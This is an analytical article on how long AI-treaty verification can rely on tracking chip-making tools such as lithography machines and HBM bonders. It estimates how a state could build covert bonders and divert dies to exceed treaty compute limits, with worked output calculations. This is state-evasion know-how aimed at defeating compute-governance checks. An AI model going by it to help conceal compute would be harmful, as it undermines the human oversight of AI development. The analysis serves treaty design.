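# Time to indigenization: how long AI treaty verification can rely on controlled chip-making tools

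## Why proposed AI treaties rely on a few chip-making tools

Time to indigenization, or replication time, is how long a state cut off from foreign suppliers needs to make a controlled tool itself, well enough for the use in question. The concept applies wherever governments try to control a technology through the machines that produce it. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several proposed international treaties would try to detect secret chip production by monitoring the few firms that sell the necessary equipment. This works only while nobody else can build that equipment. No such treaty exists, and the proposals come from researchers and advocacy groups.

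### What a treaty would limit

Most proposals begin with training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data. They usually measure training by the total number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In its 2026 *Summary* of verification methods, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, calls this count a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set a ceiling on training, ranging a thousandfold from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

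A limit on training is hard to enforce without also limiting how many chips anyone may keep together unmonitored. The strictest such limit is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It allows 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, an AI processor from 2022. The number follows from the draft's training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a cheater with one such cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where its prohibition begins. Scher and colleagues also warn that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given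 capability about threefold each year, so a limit that is safe at signing may be too loose a few years later.

Software is much harder for inspectors to track than chips. Anyone can copy a model onto a disk, and a researcher can memorize a better training method. Chips are physical, expensive (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and slow to make. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain is narrow.

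The proposals focus on chip production mainly to avoid an endless search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws ten megawatts and has a large cooling plant, if nobody is trying to hide it. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a shipping container. If every new chip is recorded at the factory, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the treaty starts. Otherwise it has to continue for as long as the treaty lasts, and it gets harder as the clusters that matter get smaller.

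### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Each die starts as part of a thin round wafer in a fabrication plant, or fab. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, which add and remove material until the wafer carries a complete circuit. Each machine costs from $5 million to nearly $400 million, and equipment makes up 70 to 80% of the cost of a new fab.

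The logic die does the arithmetic. Lithography machines define its finest features by projecting a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

Memory is made by a separate process. A fast processor is of little use if it must wait for data, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. To make HBM, a manufacturer produces ordinary memory dies, runs tiny vertical connections through them, and stacks them on a base die that handles communication with the processor. A machine called a bonder joins the dies. Thermocompression bonders press each die onto the stack with heat and force. Hybrid bonding, a newer method, joins copper and insulator surfaces directly without solder bumps and produces a thinner stack.

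Advanced packaging then joins the separate dies into one working unit. Leading AI chips use TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process, which places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*). The packaged chips are then tested and assembled into servers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, dates the logic die to about 16 weeks before shipment and the packaging to about 8 weeks before. It estimates that memory, the most expensive component, rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

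### Who supplies each step

A chokepoint is a step that depends on so few suppliers that watching or stopping them affects all production. The accelerator supply chain has several. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still counted one maker of EUV machines (ASML, in the Netherlands), one firm with nearly all advanced logic production (TSMC, in Taiwan), which also dominates packaging, and three producers of HBM. Those three made 97% of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Memory makers and foundries around the world rely on bonders from South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor for HBM, and the company warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027, as reported by Hsiao (2026) in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*. Ordinary packaging and testing are less concentrated. MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, lists firms in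 Taiwan, the United States and China, and puts China's share of the market at a quarter.

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One maker |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | About 90% of production (Epoch AI) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 97% of wafers (AI Frontiers) |
| Bonders for HBM | Hanmi prominent | Relied on by memory makers and foundries worldwide (Hsiao) |
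| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No rival at similar scale or yield (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Conventional packaging and testing | ASE, Amkor, JCET | Dispersed; a quarter in China (MacroPolo) |

A fourth memory producer, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is growing inside China. In February 2026 AI Frontiers reported that CXMT was making second-generation HBM and developing the third, about three to four years behind the leaders. It estimated that Chinese firms would make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators of roughly H100 performance, though it called the figure highly uncertain. A treaty that monitored only the three big memory makers would miss this production. But CXMT depends on lithography machines from ASML and other equipment from American and Japanese firms, so chip-making tools remain a chokepoint.

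Treaty designers must also choose which machines to track. Only one company makes EUV lithography machines, but tracking those alone would not bound Chinese output. Chinese fabs own many older lithography machines and can make finer patterns with them by exposing a wafer several times, though this is slower and causes more defects. Bonders are worth tracking because they stack the memory dies in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which every major designer of AI chips, including Huawei, uses regardless of how the logic die is made.

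### From sales records to a ceiling on secret output

The method grew out of a suggestion in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) that inspectors could use a chip plant's floor area or number of lithography machines to bound how many chips it can make. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) had already described states reporting the locations of their AI chips and the machines that make them. Inspectors could combine these ideas to draw inferences about factories they have not seen.

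Proposed AI treaties rely on a few chip-making tools because these have so few suppliers that inspectors could obtain a record of every machine ever sold. Inspectors would then locate the machines, except those they can confirm were destroyed, and check that each site's output matches what the state has declared. Any undeclared production, meaning AI chips made outside reported facilities, would then have to come from machines that were sold but that inspectors had neither found nor confirmed destroyed.

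In symbols, let N be the number of bonders sold, K the number accounted for, r the most dies one bonder can place in a year, and d the number of stacked dies in one accelerator. Then

secret accelerators per year ≤ (N − K + H) × r / d,

where H is the number of bonders that the state has built for itself in secret. The tool-based check takes H to be zero. Replication time is how long that assumption stays true.

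Some invented round numbers show how much one missing bonder could change the ceiling. Suppose a bonder places 100 dies an hour and runs 8,000 hours a year, and each accelerator needs 64 memory dies, in eight stacks of eight. The missing machine could then supply 12,500 accelerators a year before defects. If each matched an H100, together they would form a cluster near the size that satellites can spot, and almost 800 times the unmonitored limit in MIRI's draft. A faster machine would supply proportionally more. The records therefore have to be nearly complete, and a few home-made bonders would matter as much as a few stolen ones.

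Verification faces two practical difficulties even before any state copies the tools. First, states will have bought equipment before the treaty. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT had probably acquired enough machines to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027. Inspectors would have to reconstruct those purchases from suppliers' books, then locate the machines in a country that had strong reasons to be discreet about them at the time. Second, a machine's delivery address does not establish where its output goes. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two Chinese fab buildings that operate as one, joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them. One is on the US trade blacklist and works on advanced logic. The other may import equipment freely because it officially runs only older processes. A customs form would list a machine as delivered to the second building, and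 only someone inside could tell where its output went.

The tool-based check is one verification layer, meaning a largely independent way to find out whether a party is complying with a treaty. Other layers include data centre inspections and intelligence gathering, which a later section covers.

### Verification and export denial

Governments already restrict chip-making machines, but for a different purpose than treaty verification. In December 2024 the United States limited sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the equipment for making it, in order to hold back Chinese production of AI chips. AI Frontiers points to weaknesses in these rules, namely exemptions for Japanese and Dutch firms, a month's notice in which Chinese companies stockpiled memory, and the lack of any control on hybrid bonding equipment. Export controls like these are meant to stop production, while a tool-based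 check is meant to estimate how much production is possible, and would still work if the supplier sold the machine and an inspector monitored it on site. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists equipment restrictions and fab inspections as separate measures.

Controlling the same bonder can serve both denial and verification, but the two do not fail together. Denial weakens gradually. If a state builds a poor copy that works slowly and ruins many stacks, it still ends up with fewer and more expensive chips than its rivals, so the policy has achieved something. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was judging by that standard in November 2026 when he said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip supply, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

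A country's lag in chip-making tools does little to protect verification, because a secret programme doesn't have to compete on price or yield. It needs only enough working machines to exceed the treaty's limit. Once inspectors can no longer rule out home-built copies, H is unknown and they can no longer set a ceiling, even if the copies are bad or none exist.

Open copying, by contrast, does more lasting damage to export denial than to treaty verification. A state that announces a domestic bonder and sells it at home has permanently escaped denial of that tool. Verification can recover if the state declares its toolmakers and lets inspectors count the tools that leave their factories. A treaty party might accept this, but a state under embargo has little reason to.

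### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must move every group of chips above the 16 H100-equivalent limit into declared facilities.

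Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor key inputs and the plants that make AI chips, from fabrication of logic and memory through testing, packaging and assembly. It would also track each new chip until it reaches a declared facility. The article also aims to prevent any unmonitored supply chain from forming. Production would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. The treaty's council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no party can stockpile them for a sudden exit from the treaty.

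The draft restricts sales in the same article that covers verification, and it treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of chips between parties carry a presumption of approval. Sales of equipment, which the draft defines broadly enough to include advanced packaging tools, need the consensus of an Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block the shipment of even a single bonder. Sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial. The reasoning is that AI chips last a few years while a fab keeps producing them, and that a state might join, build up a supply chain with the other parties' help, and then withdraw.

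In their commentary, Scher and colleagues call the supply chain "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", though they grant that China has an emerging one of its own. The supplier counts give good support to the first claim, but the second is a forecast, and the case for relying on the supply chain depends mostly on it. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity required, and that this will probably hold "in the coming years". They add that tracking the equipment alongside the chips would strengthen the controls on fabs as compute thresholds fall. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include tracking of chip production and three include fab inspections, but only two include export controls on the machines.

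### The state of US-China talks

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement is missing, and they sketch a staged route that begins with confidence building and transparency. Diplomacy in late 2026 is near the start of that route. After a summit in Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned a dialogue on AI, due by November, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

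Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these steps involves counting chips or the machines that make them.

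Export controls on chip-making machines and chips are tightening. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, AsiaOne reported. The leaders did not resolve their dispute over export controls at the meeting, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

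## What has to be copied before the check fails

The tool-based check assumes that a state has built no bonders of its own. To estimate how long that will remain true, treaty designers must choose a starting date and define what counts as a copy, and either choice can change the estimate by years.

### When the clock starts and stops

The obvious way to measure time to indigenization is from the day a state can no longer buy the tool, its spare parts or its servicing abroad, though that day is seldom clear-cut. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but in late 2025 they still did not cover the bonders that stack HBM, according to Zakaria, in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* Earlier that year, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that Chinese memory firms were showing interest in Hanmi's bonders. By the strict definition, the period for bonders had not yet begun,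 although Chinese toolmakers were already developing their own.

One alternative is to count from the start of the state's own effort. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* does this for lithography but finds no single start date. China's EUV work began either in 2015, with a national industrial plan, or around 2021, when Huawei took a central role, and this choice alone moves the forecast by six years. For a treaty, however, the relevant number is the time remaining when inspectors begin to rely on the check, which is shorter if the state has already made progress by then.

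The end point is just as open to interpretation. The AI Futures Project criticizes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about a "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine, because a single prototype might satisfy it many years before China has machines for high-volume production. Five milestones are worth keeping apart:

1. A laboratory prototype performs the machine's central function in the hands of the people who built it.
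2. A factory-tested machine has run on real wafers inside a chipmaker's plant.
3. A qualified machine has satisfied a chipmaker that it can make products for sale.
4. A machine built in quantity comes off a production line, with each unit performing like the last.
5. A machine free of imported parts depends on no foreign supplier, even for spares.

China's EUV machine is a laboratory prototype that was completed in early 2025 and takes up nearly a whole factory floor. It generates EUV light but has not yet produced a working chip, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Chinese firms have got further with an older type, the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, which sends its light through a layer of water. SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, has been testing a domestic version since September 2025.

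The milestones need not come in order. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports that the maker of these DUV machines has started building them in quantity, with plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, although the design still needs validation and some critical parts come from Japan.

Chinese lithography has stalled at qualification before. SMEE, the country's oldest lithography firm, built a prototype of a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has made no commercial sales of it since. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had verified such machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fabs. The AI Futures Project notes that even ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV tools from 2006 to 2019.

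There is less public evidence on stacking equipment, but some of it shows more advanced progress. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, stated in its 2026 half-year report that customers had begun to adopt its die-to-wafer hybrid bonder, a machine that joins individual dies to a wafer. That puts it somewhere between factory testing and qualification. 박 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, reported that another Chinese firm had supplied polishing machines to a memory maker's HBM line and that a third firm's machine for cutting wafers into dies was in customer trials. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* found no indication of how ready the domestic HBM tools were for mass production.

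### Why a secret programme can stop early

A company that wants to sell bonders has to reach the later milestones, because its customers compare costs. Kulicke & Soffa, an established bonder maker, calculated in *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016) that thermocompression bonding costs about as much per package as ordinary soldering only when the machine places around 1,000 dies an hour. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2022 that the ordinary machines place 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour and cost about $450,000 each, while an advanced thermocompression bonder places 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and costs $1.25 million. A domestic copy that ran at a third of the normal speed would find few buyers.

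A commercial rival also has to match tools that keep improving. Hanmi plans to launch its next model in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*). For stacks of 16 dies, the toolmaker ASMPT is tightening placement accuracy from just under 2 micrometres to below 0.8, according to its chief scientist (Eitan, *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*).

A secret programme can copy an older machine, as long as it does the job. Kulicke & Soffa's 2015 model placed dies to within 2 micrometres, when the first generation of HBM was in volume production. This suggests that the programme could copy a machine much less advanced than those now on sale, though it does not prove that a ten-year-old design could stack the memory in an H100, whose dies are harder to handle.

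The copy does not have to work the same way either. SK Hynix uses a method called mass reflow, which melts all the joints in a stack at once, and CXMT is reportedly adopting it, according to Zakaria. A machine that only has to position dies and hold them in place may be easier to build than one that completes every joint itself. SK Hynix still buys thermocompression bonders, so mass reflow has not made them redundant. Still, a treaty that defined the controlled tool by its design would miss substitutes. It would be safer to define the tool by function, as any machine that can stack memory dies accurately enough for HBM.

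Chinese firms already accept poor economics when making chips openly. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that SMIC's most advanced process costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and that as few as 20% of its chips are usable. A state programme with a strategic purpose could tolerate worse economics than SMIC, which has customers to satisfy.

Imported parts also matter less to a secret programme. A toolmaker under embargo has to secure a steady supply for years, while a programme that wants ten machines needs only ten sets of parts and some spares. It could buy these before the treaty starts, or through intermediaries, as China's EUV project reportedly did when it collected components from second-hand markets. At SemiAnalysis's price, ten commercial bonders would cost $12.5 million, and a government could easily afford copies at ten times that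 price.

A secret programme therefore needs a machine that keeps working in a factory, and a handful of copies of it. The programme does not need paying customers' approval, a production line or a domestic supply chain. The check can fail around the factory-test milestone, perhaps years before the industry would consider the tool competitive.

The copy still has to be fairly reliable, because errors compound. Tom's Hardware notes that a single misstep can ruin a whole HBM package. If each join succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and one bad join spoils the stack, then a stack of eight dies is good with probability q^8. A 40% share of good stacks corresponds to about 89% success per join. At 70% per join, only 6% of stacks are good, and at 50% only 0.4%. The share also falls as stacks get taller. At 89% per join, it is 25% for twelve dies and 16% for sixteen, so a secret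 programme would have good reason to keep its stacks short.

### From bonders to accelerators

The formula in the previous section gave a ceiling. To estimate what a secret programme would actually make, it also needs working hours and spoiled stacks:

accelerators per year = bonders × die placements per hour × productive hours per year × share of good stacks ÷ (dies per stack × stacks per accelerator)

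Suppose a state has ten home-made bonders, each of which places 300 dies an hour for 5,000 hours a year. Together they place 15 million dies a year, enough for 1,875,000 stacks of eight. If 40% of the stacks are good, 750,000 remain, enough for 150,000 accelerators a year at five stacks each.

Most of these inputs have some support:

- **Speed.** 300 dies an hour is slow for a commercial machine. Kulicke & Soffa gave 900 to 1,100 for its production methods in 2016, and up to 1,726 for an improved process on a machine with two bonding heads. Those are a seller's figures, but SemiAnalysis's range of 500 to 1,000 is not far below them. Heating and cooling the bonding head took 71% of the cycle in one of the company's examples, so a copy with a poor heater might be slow and still make sound joints.
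- **Yield.** Zakaria cites experts who did not expect CXMT to get above 40% good HBM3 (the generation used in the H100) before the second half of 2026.
- **Stack layout.** An H100 has five working stacks of eight dies. CXMT planned stacks of eight for 2026 and twelve for 2027, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*.
- **Working hours.** 5,000 hours is an assumption, equal to 57% of the year.

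The table varies these inputs for the same ten bonders. The two worst cases are invented, to test how far the result can fall.

| Case | Dies per hour | Hours per year | Good stacks | Dies per accelerator | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial speed | 1,000 | 5,000 | 40% | 40 | 500,000 |
| Base case | 300 | 5,000 | 40% | 40 | 150,000 |
| Stacks of twelve | 300 | 5,000 | 25% | 60 | 62,500 |
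| Slow, unreliable copy | 100 | 2,000 | 10% | 40 | 5,000 |
| Barely working copy | 50 | 1,000 | 6% | 40 | 750 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 600, mostly because the quality of the copy varies. They exclude losses in the later packaging steps, which would lower every result.

An inspector who wants a strict ceiling rather than an estimate has to assume that everything goes well for the cheater. One bonder running all year at 1,726 dies an hour, with no spoiled stacks, would supply about 378,000 accelerators, although no factory works like that.

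Ten bonders would also be easy to house. Kulicke & Soffa's machine measured 3.2 by 1.4 metres, so ten would cover about 45 square metres, plus room for operators and clean-air equipment. Commercial lines are several times larger. Samsung, for example, is preparing one with about 50 hybrid bonders (Wang 2026, *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line*). Hanmi alone could build 264 bonders a year in 2024 (Asia Business Daily, *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge*), so a secret programme could get by with about two weeks of its output.

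### How many accelerators matter

Whether 750 or 150,000 accelerators would threaten a treaty depends on what they could train. In practice an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them do 4 × 10^17. At that rate they would take 29 days to pass 10^24 operations, the threshold for prohibition in MIRI's draft. With the lower-precision arithmetic assumed for the draft's cluster limit, the same run would take 12 days.

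A thousand H100s is therefore a reasonable treaty-relevant quantity, and about a tenth of what satellites can reliably find. A patient cheater could manage with fewer, since 80 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in a year. Scher and colleagues list the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would take a thousand H100s four months. They also write that frontier development needs thousands of chips, so a thousand-chip cluster would break the treaty without putting its owner at the frontier.

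In the base case, memory for 1,000 accelerators requires 100,000 die placements. One bonder could do that in 333 hours, or two weeks of continuous running. Two of the slow, unreliable copies would need a year. The number of machines becomes a serious obstacle only with the barely working copy, because the state would need about 14 of them. If the finished accelerators were a third as fast as an H100, all these figures would triple, but one bonder in the base case would still finish in six weeks.

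The 150,000 accelerators in the base case could perform more than 10^24 operations in under five hours. After the first one or two working copies, additional bonders have little effect on whether a state can break the treaty, but they increase how large a violation it can commit, provided it has enough dies to use them.

### Dies become the limit

Ten bonders in the base case would use 15 million memory dies a year, and the accelerators would need at least 150,000 good logic dies. Those are large numbers for a secret programme. Analysts disagree about which kind of die is scarcer in China. Zakaria calls HBM the key bottleneck, while Fedasiuk and Torres consider logic the most consequential and the hardest to replicate, but neither source treats bonding machines as the main obstacle.

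Fedasiuk and Torres estimate logic capacity with a calculation much like the one for bonders. ASML shipped 129 immersion DUV machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers took about 70% of its DUV sales, which suggests they bought close to 90 of the machines. Each could make at most 2.4 million wafer exposures a year, but a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of those need two to four exposures. They conclude that the 90 machines could sustain several million wafers a year. At roughly 100 exposures per wafer, the machines could process only about two million, so the higher figure probably assumes that older machines handle the easier layers. They expect China's whole fleet to be able to meet Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. The base case would take nearly a tenth of that number.

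Memory would be easier to divert. CXMT processes roughly 200,000 wafers a month, according to Notebookcheck. If each wafer yielded 500 usable HBM dies (an assumed round number), the base case would need 30,000 wafers a year, a little over 1% of CXMT's output.

The supply of dies limits a large secret programme but hardly limits a small one. A thousand accelerators would need about 200 memory wafers, a thousandth of what CXMT processes in a month. Even the barely working copy, which wastes far more dies, would need only about 1,400 wafers. A logic wafer has room for around 60 dies the size of an H100's. At SMIC's worst reported yield, 12 of them would work, so about 80 wafers would be enough. To notice losses that small, inspectors would have to account for individual wafers at every fab. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the methods this would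 take, including custody records for components along the supply chain, inventory audits and continuous monitoring inside fabs.

A state could also store dies before a treaty begins and stack them later. Fedasiuk and Torres report that most of the roughly 800,000 accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025 used wafers that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts about covert fabs offer little reassurance here, because a programme with stored dies would need bonders, packaging equipment and a building, but not a fab.

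### When inspectors can no longer rule out a copy

The check can also fail while no working copy exists, once inspectors lose confidence that there is none.

Sales figures, market share and customer orders appear once a tool is qualified or in quantity production, but a secret programme needs only a few machines that work in a factory. Until those public signs appear, outsiders have to rely mostly on rumours and company statements, both of which have a poor record in Chinese chipmaking. Claims that Chinese toolmakers had reached 5 nanometres circulated for years before they were disproven, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced a 28-nanometre machine online, and the post soon disappeared. Two years later the model number in a government contract revived the rumour, though the contract was probably for a less advanced machine.

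Companies' silence is no more informative than their announcements. Zakaria writes that CXMT rarely makes public statements and that its real capabilities are hard to judge from outside. The AI Futures Project could not confirm the founding date of Yuliangsheng, whose DUV machine SMIC is testing. The project advises forecasters to discount announcements and watch whether chipmakers run real wafers on domestic machines. That is sensible advice for following the industry, but forecasters could not watch a secret programme's wafer runs.

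Such doubts have already arisen for bonders, both because of Naura's announcement and because China's largest toolmakers are buying their way into hybrid bonding, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*. Nobody outside knows whether Naura's machine can stack HBM at a useful yield. But an inspector relying on public evidence could not certify in December 2026 that China has no home-built machine that can. A treaty signed now would have to put Chinese toolmakers under inspection from the start, or its verification would support a weaker claim about China than about countries without a toolmaking industry.

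The check stops being useful when a copy works or when inspectors can no longer rule one out, whichever comes first. If a copy works before inspectors suspect one, they go on reporting a ceiling that is false, and other parties rely on it. Doubt alone deprives the treaty of a source of evidence, even though nobody has cheated. An honest state cannot then easily prove that it has no machine, so its rivals may demand more intrusive inspections or start preparing programmes of their own as a hedge.

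Even a small chance of a secret programme can raise the ceiling on hidden output that inspectors are able to guarantee. If they cannot rule out ten hidden bonders like those in the base case, they can promise only that secret output is below 150,000 accelerators a year, whether they put the chance of such a programme at 5% or at 50%. A government could create this doubt without building anything, by announcing a domestic bonder, for prestige or as a bargaining chip, and refusing to let anyone inspect it.

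## How long replication takes: forecasts for chip-making tools

No one appears to have published a forecast of when China, or any other state, will build its own bonders. Forecasters have concentrated on lithography machines, which are much harder to make. Their dates for China range from 2028 to 2044, but much of this spread comes from different definitions of success. Events in 2025 and 2026 have begun to test these dates and also provide some basis for an estimate about bonders.

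### Counting forward from ASML

The most detailed public forecast is by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and The Substrate, which published it in June 2026. It estimates when Chinese immersion DUV machines will be in large-scale commercial use for making 7-nanometre chips, and when Chinese EUV machines will be for chips of 5 nanometres or below. (The figure refers to a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller means newer.) China already makes 7-nanometre chips, but on ASML's machines, so it cannot expand that production without imports or a domestic replacement.

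The project calculates each date in two ways. Its industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took to bring a technology from first development to commercial use, then adds that interval to the year China started. For immersion DUV, the earliest starting point is 1988, when Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine. TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production with immersion machines 30 years later, in 2018. SMEE was founded in 2002, so adding 30 years gives 2032. Counting instead from 1991, when ASML shipped its first commercial DUV machine, shortens the interval to 27 years, but SMEE's first comparable machine came in 2011, so the estimate becomes 2038.

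For EUV, the interval was 23 years, from 1997, when an industry consortium formed to develop the technology commercially, to 2020, when TSMC used it for 5-nanometre production. Adding 23 years to the two possible Chinese starting dates, 2015 and 2021, gives 2038 and 2044.

The product-level method instead matches China's best current machine to the old ASML machine it most resembles. The project judges that Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometre immersion prototype of 2025 is close to what ASML had in 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a machine capable of 7 nanometres, and TSMC began commercial production at that level three years later. At the same pace, China would reach these two milestones in 2033 and 2036. China's EUV prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC began 5-nanometre production.

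| Method | Immersion DUV at 7 nm | EUV at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-level | 2032 to 2038 | 2038 to 2044 |
| Product-level | 2033 to 2036 | 2037 to 2039 |

The project uses the middle of each range as its median, which is around 2035 for immersion machines and between 2038 and 2041 for EUV. It calls these dates base rates, or starting points that forecasters should adjust for everything else known about China's effort, and says that any date in the 2020s needs strong justification.

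The main weakness, as the project acknowledges, is that all these numbers come from one firm. ASML had 98.7% of the immersion market in 2024 and is the only company that has ever sold an EUV machine. A single case is enough for a best guess, but not for estimating how wide the range around that guess should be. Even if ASML's effort and China's were independent draws from the same pool of possible efforts, China would have an even chance of being faster, and ASML's history would not indicate by how much. The two efforts also differ, because ASML had to invent what China can copy but had better suppliers and customers.

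The two methods agree fairly well, but this adds little confidence because both use the same TSMC dates as end points. The ranges reflect only uncertainty about which dates to pair, and other pairs from ASML's history would widen them. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 14 years before 7-nanometre production. If Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype is the Chinese equivalent, the same gap gives 2039. Immersion machines use an argon fluoride laser, and ASML first sold a machine with that light source in 1998, 20 years before 7-nanometre production. SMEE's unsold 2011 prototype also used that type of laser, so a 20-year gap would give 2031.

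ASML's intervals also reflect how quickly the whole industry advanced, because for most of the 30 years between 1988 and 2018 no chipmaker was trying to make 7-nanometre chips. A follower with a fixed target could move faster. This objection matters most for the industry-level method, but it also applies to the product-level method. However, SMEE's record is a reason not to shorten the dates too far. After more than two decades of state support, it has made sustained sales of only the oldest type of lithography machine.

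### Rival forecasts

In September 2026, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that China would produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years (2028 to 2031). They did not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, the analysts judged from China's patents for light sources and laser subsystems that it was about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines.

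Patents are an indirect measure of progress on a complete machine, and these cover only the light source. The weakest part of China's EUV prototype is its optics, according to people with knowledge of the project quoted in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Comparing light sources could therefore make the whole effort look more mature than it is. A secret programme may also leave some of its best work unpatented, which would make it look less mature.

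Dylan Patel, of SemiAnalysis, was more optimistic about China's prospects in a March 2026 interview. He expected China to have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, "for sure", and working EUV machines that it could not yet make in large numbers. He thought China might be building around 100 DUV machines a year by then, but called this "a shot in the dark" because some Chinese toolmakers still buy lenses and other parts from Japan.

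Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. This figure describes a lag in chipmaking, though people often repeat it as a forecast of when China will have EUV. A country can stay 10 years behind indefinitely while still reaching each milestone. Fouquet's remarks in a May 2026 interview with TechCrunch, which AIChief reposted, bear more directly on replication. He recalled that ASML had its first EUV image 30 years ago and then needed 20 years of hard work to produce a manufacturing system.

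The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed seven experts in 2021. According to the AI Futures Project, which criticizes the survey, CSET asked them when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. An uncompetitive industry can still make working machines, so even a precise answer would not show when verification based on controlled tools would stop working. Seven people are also too few to show how much expert opinion varies.

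| Forecaster | Milestone in China | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, reported by TNW | Immersion machines produced in high volume | 2028 to 2031 |
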